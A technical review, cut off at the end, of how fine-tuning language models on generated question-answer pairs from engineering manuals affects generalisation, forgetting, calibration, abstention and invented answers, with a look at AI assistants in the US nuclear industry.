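Chu and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that supervised fine-tuning does well on familiar tasks but often fails when the instructions change, while reinforcement learning handles such changes better. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of that work in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* and reached a different conclusion. One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on a 6 × 6 grid with one box and the commands "up", "down",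 "left" and "right". In some tests they renamed the commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and explained the new names in the prompt. In others they made the puzzle harder.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Familiar puzzles | Commands renamed as numbers | 10 × 10 grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Answers, with varied command names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
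| Worked reasoning, with varied command names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

The model trained only on answers fell from 98% to zero, although the puzzles were no harder. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a fake version of the test in which the prompt told the model to use numbers as commands, but the program accepted only the old command names. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new instruction. They suggest that it learned to disregard that part of the prompt because the command names never changed during training. Varying the names removed the problem.

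The same could happen with a plant manual. If every training pair comes from one plant, the plant's name in the question never affects the answer, so fine-tuning doesn't train the model to use it. The model could then give that plant's pump limit when asked about another plant.

Varied names did not help with harder puzzles, where worked reasoning made more difference. This was clearer in the second task, a card game in which players combine the values of four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king counted as 10 or less. When the researchers made them count as 12, the Qwen model scored 7% after training on answers alone, 9% with varied card values, 85% with worked reasoning and 90% with both.

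Two features of the experiment weaken these results somewhat. Lin and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one with the best average over the tests, including the shifted ones. A plant team can't choose a model this way because it doesn't have future questions to test on. Lin and colleagues also took the worked reasoning from a model that they had first trained on each puzzle with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that supervised fine-tuning can pass on a strategy that reinforcement learning found, which is a weaker claim than that it can replace reinforcement learning.

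### What differs between the experiments

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in set-up. Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. Others trained only briefly, used solutions of uneven quality or started from weak models. To see how much these differences matter, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on mathematics and tested it on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 44.1%.

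| Training data | Science score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with long reasoning and checked answers | 63.3% |
| The same solutions with the long reasoning removed | 48.3% |
| Another mathematics dataset, with lower-quality solutions | 38.4% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 53.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning could therefore raise or lower the score on another subject, depending on the examples. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. During long runs, scores on other subjects often fell before recovering, so a team that stopped early could wrongly conclude that the gain does not carry over.

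How reinforcement learning compares with supervised fine-tuning can also depend on the training settings. Li and colleagues took a model that found the weakest storey in 66.0% of a harder set of frames and trained it further with each method separately. With the usual settings for each, supervised fine-tuning reached 74.7% and reinforcement learning 68.7%. With the same number of steps and the same learning rate (which controls how far each step changes the weights), both reached 76.0%. At a learning rate ten times higher, supervised fine-tuning scored 68.7% and reinforcement learning 48.7%.

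The evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning can lead models to memorise when training answers are short and prompts do not vary, as in many question-answer pairs generated from manuals. It does not support the general claim that supervised fine-tuning only memorises. The reactor-operator study by Hwang and colleagues is closer to the conditions that favour generalisation, because its training examples explained each answer step by step.

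### Methods carry over better than facts

Each puzzle's prompt contains everything needed to solve it, and the same laws apply to three-storey and six-storey frames. A model can learn a method from these tasks and use it on a new case, as with the murder mysteries in the semantic-duplicates experiment, but it cannot do this with a fact such as a pump's minimum flow.

The favourable results therefore apply to an engineering assistant's reasoning, not its recall. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning about pumps might help a model explain why a pump overheats at low flow, or diagnose a shut valve from two gauge readings.

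Narrow topic coverage in the training data can also limit the gain on a skill that does carry over. Ferrazzi and colleagues chose three unseen collections for marking terms, each less like the training data than the one before. The first had the same kind of term as the training data, in different patient notes. The second had diseases, which the models had practised marking, but under slightly different rules. The third had cognitive symptoms in psychiatric records, a kind of term absent from training.

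| Unseen collection | Gain, Gemma | Gain, Llama | Gain, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of term, different notes | 27.1 | 26.1 | 21.0 |
| Practised kind of term, different rules | 11.8 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| New kind of term | 3.4 | 18.9 | 9.9 |

All three models gained least on the new kind of term, but each still improved. Because there was only one collection at each distance, other differences between the records could explain part of the pattern.

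A model can also do worse when a question takes a form it hasn't learned. In the frame experiment, a model predicted the effect of an added brace well when the description of the frame already included the brace. Its accuracy was 15 points lower when it received the original description and an instruction to add a brace to a particular storey. Training on about 4,000 examples in the second form closed the gap. An operator who reports a change since the last inspection is using this second form, and a dataset generated from a manual may contain few such questions.

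### Loss of earlier abilities

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training on the new examples changes weights that other abilities depend on.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on medical calculations. They then gave it six general tests: one of knowledge and reasoning, four of programming and one of arithmetic.

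| Training | Medical calculations | Knowledge and reasoning | Average of the six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 41.9% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.4% | 10.9% | 2.6% |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 54.4% | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| Anchored Learning | 56.3% | 35.6% | 51.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was far better at medical calculations but failed almost completely at other tasks. Its score on programming exercises, for example, fell from 73.8% to 1.2%. A drop this large probably means that the model stopped answering in a usable form, and it may still have known some of what it knew before. The researchers changed all of the model's weights. Many engineering teams instead use low-rank adaptation, which may reduce the loss.

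Even at a low learning rate, fine-tuning left traces of the training format. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model at the low rate on algebra-like school problems, then asked it to make 78 from 55, 56 and 77. The original model found 77 + 56 − 55. The fine-tuned model defined variables, as its training examples did, and answered (55 + 56) × 77, which is 8,547.

Their remedy, Anchored Learning, makes the change in smaller stages. The team first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then starts again from the original model and trains it towards a mixture of its own predictions and the copy's. In the simplest version the target is

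q = (1 − α)p + αs

Here p is the current model's probability for each possible next piece of text, s is the copy's, and α sets the size of the stage. The team recomputes the mixture after each stage. If every stage fits its target exactly, five stages with α = 0.5 reduce the original model's share of the target to 1/32. The model therefore ends close to the ordinary fine-tuned copy on the training questions, which is consistent with its score of 56.3%. The benefit appears on other questions, where the small stages seem to disturb the model's answers less.

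The method takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much training time and memory. Lowering the learning rate needs no extra time or memory and prevented most of the same loss, so a team might try that first.

Some other remedies could be a bad choice for teaching safety limits, because they protect old abilities by making the model learn less from surprising text. One that Wang and colleagues tested skips the words to which the original model gives the lowest probability. It kept most of the general abilities, but the medical score only rose from 13.3% to 14.7%. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Should SFT Learn?* that an unlikely word in a training answer may be a poor match for the model, or it may be exactly what the example is meant to teach. A plant's unusual minimum flow is an example of the second kind.

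An average can also hide the loss of one ability. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with long worked reasoning. Its mathematics average rose from 20.1% to 36.8%, while its average on seven other tests fell by only 2.2 points. Several of those seven scores rose, but the model went from following 78.1% of formatting and wording instructions to following 33.5%. An assistant that loses this ability may ignore a request to answer only from the attached procedure. With the researchers' own method, which limits how far each update can raise the probability of a word, the model followed 69.8% of the instructions and averaged 35.9% in mathematics.

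An engineering team should check abilities that the training pairs never exercise, such as arithmetic, unit conversion and following instructions. It should also check diagram reading, which fine-tuning did not clearly improve in the reactor-operator study.

### Why both models have to take the shifted test

Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on one plant's manuals and tests it on 500 familiar questions and 500 questions about another plant. The fine-tuned model scores 90% and 64%. The team might conclude that the training carried over in part. It can't know this until the base model has answered the same questions:

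| | Familiar questions | Shifted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model | 90% | 64% |
| Change | +30 points | −6 points |

In this invented case, fine-tuning made the model worse on the other plant's questions. If the base model had scored 40% on them, a score of 64% after fine-tuning would have been a gain of 24 points. The drop from 90% to 64% doesn't show whether fine-tuning helped or hurt on the other plant's questions, because it also depends on how hard the two sets of questions are.

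The team should then compare the individual answers before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning corrected 40 answers to the shifted questions and made 70 correct ones wrong, McNemar's test gives (70 − 40)² / 110, or 8.2, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The team can use the 70 newly wrong answers to see in which subjects the model got worse.

The fine-tuned model may still be the better choice on average. With these scores, it gives more correct answers than the base model if more than one sixth of the questions are familiar. But if the shifted questions are the dangerous ones, the average is a poor basis for choosing, and the team could send those questions to the base model with the relevant documents, or to a person.

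A fair comparison also requires a good prompt for the base model. In the Italian study, the original Qwen model scored 0.2% on one unseen examination when it received only the question, and 51.8% with worked examples and a forced format. The fine-tuned model scored 39.4%, so fine-tuning appears to raise the score by 39.2 points or lower it by 12.4, depending on how the base model was prompted. A team should give both models the same aids, try several prompts on a separate set of questions and compare the models using the best prompt for each.

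### When a standard is revised

A revised standard is a harder case for fine-tuning because the old answers are now wrong. Several projects prefer retrieval for this reason. *GAIus* (2025) says a legal assistant covering many statutes might need fine-tuning every few days to keep up with amendments. *Telco-oRAG* (2025) notes that outdated telecommunications rules are difficult to remove once training has spread them through a model's weights. *Chat3GPP* (2025) answers questions about mobile-network standards using retrieval, without fine-tuning on the subject.

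These arguments are sensible, but no controlled study appears to have tested them by fine-tuning a model on one edition of a standard and comparing its performance with that of retrieval on the next edition.

Related experiments suggest that training a model further on only the revised pages of a standard could make it worse on the clauses that stayed the same. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on school mathematics, then on medical calculations, then on following instructions. At the low learning rate, its medical score fell from 50.5% after the second stage to 15.7% after the third. With Anchored Learning, it fell from 51.2% to 29.7%. Two editions of a standard have much more in common than these subjects, so the loss may be smaller, but a team that trains only on the changes should still retest the unchanged clauses.

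The other risk is that a fine-tuned model with retrieval might repeat a figure it saw many times in training, even when the search returns the correct one. For example, if its training pairs gave a minimum flow of 12% and the retrieved page gives 25%, it might still answer 12%. The Sokoban model made a similar error when it kept using the old command names although the prompt stated the new ones. Varying the command names in training prevented that error. Training on passages with varied figures, where the right answer always depends on the passage, might likewise prevent this one.

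A team could measure both risks with two editions of a standard that it already owns. It would test the base model with the new edition retrieved, the model fine-tuned on the old edition with and without the new edition retrieved, and a model fine-tuned again on the new edition. It would score changed and unchanged clauses separately. The test of the old fine-tuned model with the new edition retrieved matters most, because a plant that combines fine-tuning and retrieval will be using that setup the day after a revision. If the model still gives the old figure, replacing the page in the index is not enough to make the assistant safe.

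## Whether a fine-tuned model shows that it does not know

An assistant that repeats an outdated pump limit does less harm if it also shows doubt, because the operator can then check the manual. Doubt is useful only if the model shows it mostly when its answers are wrong. Staff will soon ignore a warning that accompanies every answer, and a model that avoids errors by refusing every question is useless.

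### Confidence and the choice to answer

Software can assign a confidence to an answer by using the probability that the model gave to the answer's words, asking the model to rate its own answer, or running the question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 of them are correct.

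To measure calibration error, a team sorts its N test answers into bands of similar confidence. For each band b, with n_b answers, it takes the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, then averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose half the answers have a confidence of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other half have a confidence of 0.70 and 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.075. The Brier score, a related measure, is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

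A selective system shows an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold usually lowers both. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) turns this trade-off into a score. With a threshold τ, a correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above τ. At τ = 0.99, one wrong answer cancels the points from 99 correct ones.

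### A threshold for 1% error, applied to another plant

Suppose a team tests its fine-tuned model on 1,000 new questions about its own plant and 1,000 about another plant, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Own plant: questions | Wrong | Other plant: questions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 600 | 3 | 250 | 30 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 5 | 200 | 50 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 100 | 12 | 250 | 100 |
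| Below 0.80 | 100 | 40 | 300 | 180 |

The team wants at most 1% of the answers to be wrong, so it sets the threshold at 0.90. On its own plant, the system then answers 800 questions and gets 8 wrong, or 1%. On the other plant, it answers 450 and gets 80 wrong, or 17.8%. That is about half the 36% error rate without abstaining, but still far above the target. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduces the other plant's error rate to 12%, with 30 errors in 250 answers.

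A small share of shifted questions is enough to push the risk over the limit. If 100 of 1,000 questions are shifted, the system answers 720 of the familiar questions and 45 of the shifted ones. About 7 of the familiar answers and 8 of the shifted ones are wrong, so the risk doubles to 2%.

The 1% error rate is uncertain even for the team's own plant, since 8 errors in 800 answers are compatible with a true rate of 1.8%. To account for such uncertainty, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Even a threshold of 0.95 would fail here under that rule, because 3 errors in 600 answers are compatible with a true rate of 1.3%. More test questions would solve this problem, but only for the team's own plant.

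### What happened when researchers tried this

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, introduced this design for question answering. They trained BERT to find answers in Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were similar to the training questions and half came from one of five other datasets. When BERT gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones. A single probability threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions.

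Their remedy was a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether BERT's answer is right from its probabilities, its length and the length of the passage. They compared how many questions each method could answer while keeping 80% of the answers correct:

| Method | Questions answered |
|---|---|
| Threshold on BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| Calibrator trained on familiar questions | 53.7% |
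| Calibrator trained on familiar questions and a different unfamiliar dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect selection | 74.9% |

The third row is encouraging for engineers because the extra training questions came from a different dataset than the test. A team might improve its assistant's judgement at a new plant by calibrating it on questions about a second plant it already knows. But the gain was modest, and BERT only had to pick out words from a given passage.

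Terven and colleagues ran a more recent version with Qwen3-14B, which had to answer from memory. They trained a selector to predict which of the model's answers were right, calibrated it on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. At a threshold of 0.85, a calibrated system should get at most 15% of its answers wrong. The selector got 11.3% wrong on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, it answered only 4.3% of the questions and got 33.8% of those wrong. Over two thresholds, the selector's risk rose from 14.5% on TriviaQA to 43.0% on NQ-Open. The risk for a simpler filter, which used the model's rating of its own answers, rose from 23.0% to 63.6%.

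Strict grading explains some of these errors. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. After the researchers corrected these grades, the selector's score on NQ-Open was too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than refusing everything.

A model's confidence is much less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones when the text is far from its training material. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that mark names in financial text. On familiar text, keeping only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the error rate from 34.3% to below 2%. On somewhat different text, keeping only a small share of sentences cut the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no confidence measure found a usefully large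 set of correct ones.

### Confidence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compares 12 such scores on six models before and after fine-tuning for translation, reading questions and school mathematics. Of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, 112 got worse and 104 got better, and the original model's results did not predict which would get worse. In one example, the original model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.70.

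A fine-tuned model's confidence scores depend partly on how closely an answer resembles the training data. An answer that gives a superseded limit in the exact wording of the training pairs could therefore get a high score. A team that retrains its model has to set its confidence threshold again, even if accuracy has not changed.

Fine-tuning can also make the confidence a model states in words less reliable. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score by 14.7 points on a test of common misconceptions. But training can also improve stated confidence. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training GPT-4.1-mini to state a confidence that matched how consistently it answered. The model's calibration also improved on medical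 and legal questions that were not in its training data. However, that training taught the model no new facts, whereas engineering teams fine-tune mainly to teach them.

### Invented answers after learning new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether learning new facts leads a model to invent answers. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S short questions about people, places and works, using ten prompts and repeated sampling, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions that it could answer only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

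When half the training facts were unknown to the model, its accuracy was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point and 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When all of them were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% between those points, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on the facts the original model had known best. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. An engineering team can't rely on early stopping if it is training the model to learn those unknown facts, such as one plant's pump limits.

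The damage also extended to types of questions that were absent from training. Gekhman and colleagues, who tested only one model, took this as a sign that it had learned to give answers that had no basis in what it knew.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed the loss on three other models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, but favoured a different explanation. They taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in, giving some places names made from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places fell 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the codes. Both sets were equally new to the model, so the losses should have been similar if the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge. They concluded that new facts mainly disturb stored facts about similar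 things. If the same holds in engineering, a manual for one make of pump could disturb what the base model knew about other pumps.

In the same study, self-distillation cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned almost as many new facts. This method penalises the model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. Low-rank adaptation did not prevent the loss.

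Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, studied a case closer to a company's own manuals. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on a dataset of 1,260 question-answer pairs about a software library. It answered about 82% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled training questions. The researchers then put 39 function names from the documentation through four tests, each open only to the names that had passed the one before:

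| Test | Names that passed |
|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 23 |
| Name the right function for a task | 9 |
| Pick it out from similar names | 1 |
| Compare it with a similar function in another product | 0 |

Of the 16 functions whose names gave no clue to their purpose, 3 passed the first test and none passed the second. When the researchers asked whether the library could process audio and video, the model wrongly said yes and described how. The study shows that a model with a good test score can still invent answers. Because the researchers did not measure whether the model ever declined to answer or showed low confidence, the study does not show whether a confidence threshold would have caught those answers.

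### Training pairs that always have an answer

Every generated question-answer pair comes from a passage that contains the answer, so no training example ends with "the manual does not give this figure". Each of the thousands of pairs used in fine-tuning therefore makes the model more likely to answer rather than refuse.

Gekhman and colleagues measured parts of this effect. After they fine-tuned a model on question-answer pairs, it attempted every test question. When they changed the training answer to "I don't know" for the half of the questions the model did not know, it attempted 58.7%. They do not report how often the model declined to answer before fine-tuning, so the comparison shows the effect of adding refusals but not how much the original pairs had reduced the model's refusals.

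In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a general instruction dataset into single claims and checked which ones the base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall. They then trained three versions of the model, each on 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied the facts in the answers. They asked the three versions for biographies of 500 people.

| Known claims among the factual claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Claims that were correct |
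|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

Training on unknown facts nearly eliminated refusals, even though the training data contained 302 examples of them. This does not contradict the result of Kaplan and colleagues, who measured lost knowledge rather than willingness to refuse, because the two effects may have different causes.

None of these experiments used pairs generated from engineering manuals. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of how single training examples affect abstention, describes changes in abstention during realistic fine-tuning as underexplored. It is reasonable to infer that plant assistants carry this risk, because their training pairs meet both conditions: most of the facts are new to the model, and every question has an answer.

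### Adding refusals to the training data

The obvious remedy is to add training questions whose correct answer is a refusal. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, this cut wrong answers from 57.0% of all test questions to 22.4%, and correct answers from 43.0% to 36.3%. The model avoided about five wrong answers for each correct one it lost, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer could destroy a pump.

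Other results show a higher price. Becker and colleagues also rewrote the training answers to remove claims that the base model could not recall, replacing some answers with refusals. They tested the resulting model on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The percentages below follow from their published scores:

| Kind of unanswerable question | Unanswerable questions refused: ordinary, rewritten | Answerable questions refused: ordinary, rewritten |
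|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57%, 64% | 12%, 23% |
| Invented concept | 44%, 66% | 12%, 27% |
| Real question with an invented noun | 51%, 79% | 24%, 47% |

On the last kind, the rewritten data made the model refuse 28 more of every 100 unanswerable questions, but also 23 more of every 100 answerable ones, so most of the change was a general increase in refusals.

A learned refusal may also depend on the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Plant software should therefore add the instruction to every question automatically, and the team should test the model with exactly the prompt the software sends.

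There is less evidence on referring the user to a person. *Abstain-R1* (2026) comes closest. It describes a model trained with reinforcement learning to refuse and then explain what is missing, and it reports gains in both. An operator could pass such an explanation to an engineer. A trial with staff is needed to test whether the model can choose the right engineer and whether that engineer replies in time.

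### Recent tests with unanswerable questions

A confidence threshold works poorly for spotting questions that have no answer. When Kamath and colleagues used their calibrator for this, it scored 54.0%, compared with 48.9% for always making the more common choice. The model may be confident because the question looks ordinary.

Larger and newer models do not reliably decline questions they cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, found that larger models were almost no better at declining them. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at this, although a careful instruction in the prompt helped. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), three reasoning models correctly declined between 17% and 47% of unanswerable questions. Adding an instruction and a rule for ending the reasoning early raised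 this to between 61% and 75%, while accuracy on answerable questions changed by less than 3 points.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested how 27 models answer questions from a reference that is out of date, as an old manual would be. They gave the models access to an online guide to the video game Minecraft as it stood on 31 March 2025, then asked 700 questions that the guide answers and 300 about later additions, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives. One model replied that the guide did not include this armour. Another denied that it existed and gave the figure for gold armour. A third invented a number. Thakur and colleagues count only the first reply as correct, because something missing from an old document may still exist.

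| Access to the guide | Admitted missing knowledge | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval helped greatly, but further searches made the models less likely to indicate that they lacked an answer. In one case, a model first declined to answer, then answered from a passage about a similar creature. An assistant at an industrial plant could make the same mistake by giving the limit for a similar pump instead of the one in question.

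Models fine-tuned to abstain showed the trade-off here too. For example, Trust-Align 3B flagged missing knowledge on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

### An engineering test

A plant team can adapt this design to its own documents. Four kinds of question need separate scores:

| Kind | Example | Correct response | Error |
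|---|---|---|---|
| Missing plant data | "How long can the pump run with its minimum-flow line shut?", without saying which pump | Ask which pump | One figure, as if it applied to every pump |
| False premise | "At what flow does the second minimum-flow line open?", for a pump with only one | Correct the premise and cite the page | A figure for the second line |
| Superseded standard | "Does this pump pass its test?", when the index holds only the old edition | Name the edition and refer the user to the person who keeps the standards | A verdict without the edition |
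| No answer in the corpus | "At what hydrogen level must staff leave the pump room?", when no document gives one | State that the documents give no figure and name whom to call | A figure from general knowledge, or a claim that there is no limit |

Each unanswerable question needs a matching answerable question in nearly the same words, so that the model can't pass by recognising a style of question. For the second row, the matching question would be about a pump that does have two lines. Thakur and colleagues discarded questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which would have revealed that the subject was a later addition. They also put each question inside a short description of a situation. When they tested ten models without these descriptions, all ten indicated gaps in their knowledge more often. The engineering test should include such descriptions, because operators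 usually describe a situation when they ask a question.

The team can create questions with no answer in the corpus by removing a page from the index and leaving its facts out of the training pairs. The testers still know the true answers from the removed page, so they can recognise a lucky guess. An expert should check that no other page contains those facts.

A single accuracy figure would hide the result. Suppose two models each face 400 unanswerable questions and their 400 answerable twins:

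| | Unanswerable: invented answers | Answerable: wrong answers | Answerable: needless refusals | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 120 | 12 | 8 | 82.5% |
| Model B | 20 | 6 | 140 | 79.3% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but gives five times as many wrong or invented answers. Model B refuses more than a third of the questions it should answer, which could delay an operator in an emergency. The team should set limits for both kinds of failure before the test. It should also count unsupported denials separately, because an operator may take "there is no such limit" as permission to continue.

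*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. A needless refusal after fine-tuning is worse if the original model answered correctly, because a correct answer is lost. Otherwise, the refusal may have prevented a wrong answer.

The team needs about 300 questions of each kind, or 1,200 in all, with no invented answers to show by the rule of three that the model invents answers to each kind less than 1% of the time. If the team adds refusals to the training data, it should leave out one kind of question, such as those about superseded standards, and use it only for testing. If the model then declines the three trained kinds but answers the fourth, it has learned to recognise those three kinds of question, and staff should not rely on it to flag other gaps in its knowledge.

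## Evidence from nuclear plants and their reviewers

Once staff use an assistant, its developers can learn what people really ask and whether wrong answers cause harm. Nuclear power has the best public documentation of such use. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, which reported that AI had been offered at nearly all of the 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them. But the published evidence mostly covers how quickly staff find and write documents, and very little of it covers how often the tools are wrong.

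### NIVA, an assistant built on search

In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon offered the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, to plants across North America. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) helped develop it. According to Atomic Canyon (2026), NIVA includes one assistant that answers questions in plain language and another that finds reports of past events at plants and takes follow-up questions. Answers cite the source records. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists NRC guides, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports among the documents that the first assistant uses.

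The part of NIVA that Atomic Canyon is known to have trained is its search engine, a family of models called FERMI. The company published a version in 2024, and NIVA may use a later one. Atomic Canyon's *fermi-bert-1024* describes training a BERT model on 40% Wikipedia, 30% books and 30% NRC documents. The company's *fermi-1024* describes then training the model to match questions with passages from MS MARCO, a general search dataset. Neither lists generated question-answer pairs about nuclear documents as training data. Nuclear Engineering International reports that FERMI was trained exclusively on nuclear material, which is wrong for the 2024 version.

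In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*, Atomic Canyon's head of engineering explains that FERMI retrieves passages for a separate language model, which writes the answers and will invent things if it receives the wrong passages. The launch announcement does not name that language model.

A model fine-tuned on synthetic question-answer pairs has to recall a pump's minimum flow from its weights, while NIVA looks it up. A good record for NIVA would therefore be evidence that retrieval works, but it would be little evidence of how well fine-tuned models answer questions outside their training pairs. Both share some dangers, such as giving an operator the limit for a different plant.

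### What the developers have tested

The published tests measure how well a search system finds the right document. Atomic Canyon (2024) reported that, on a test based on real users' queries, the right document was among the first ten results about 98% of the time and among the first five about 93%. If a system passed only the first five results to the language model, the model would lack the right document for about 7% of questions.

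On FermiBench, the company's own nuclear search test, two versions of FERMI scored 0.74 and 0.72, against 0.64 for a general search model. The measure, NDCG@10, rewards a search engine for putting relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. For a question with one relevant document, at position r, the score is

1 / log₂(r + 1)

This measure gives a relevant document 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth. If every question had only one relevant document, an average of 0.72 would mean that the document came first in at most 72% of searches. The other results might include a similar pump's manual or an old edition, and the language model would have to select the right document from the results.

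FERMI did no better than the general model on general search tests, so its advantage seems to come from its nuclear training. But a search score does not measure the quality of the answers. The Cessna study showed that a system can retrieve a page close to the right one and leave out a safety step.

NIVA's answers presumably received some checking during its six-month pilot. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the industry bodies helped validate the tool. Robert Austin of EPRI presented the pilot to an NRC symposium in March 2026. His slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), list milestones including training, documentation, security and a cost estimate, but no accuracy test. According to a note on the title slide, all the screenshots show unverified output. The launch announcement does not give the number of questions staff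 asked in the pilot or the number of wrong answers.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that field testing at the Diablo Canyon plant in California proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. The article gives no data for this, and proving it would take far more checked answers than most teams collect.

The industry has also lacked a common test. Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025) describes a plan by Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory (INL) to release the first comprehensive set of tests for nuclear question answering.

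### A licence draft in one day

In 2026 the US Department of Energy used AI to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*. The department estimates that this work normally takes a team of people four to six weeks. Its partners included two national laboratories, Microsoft, the AI company Everstar and the NRC.

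FedScoop reports no error count or expert assessment of the draft. The NRC took part in the trial, but that is not the same as assessing the draft or approving an application. It is also unclear whether the one day included checking. If an expert needed 30 minutes per page, checking 208 pages would take 104 hours, or 13 working days. Drafting this way could still save a lot of time, but much less than the headline figure implies.

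Other accounts from the industry have the same gap:

| Use | Reported effect on time | Reported errors in answers or drafts |
|---|---|---|
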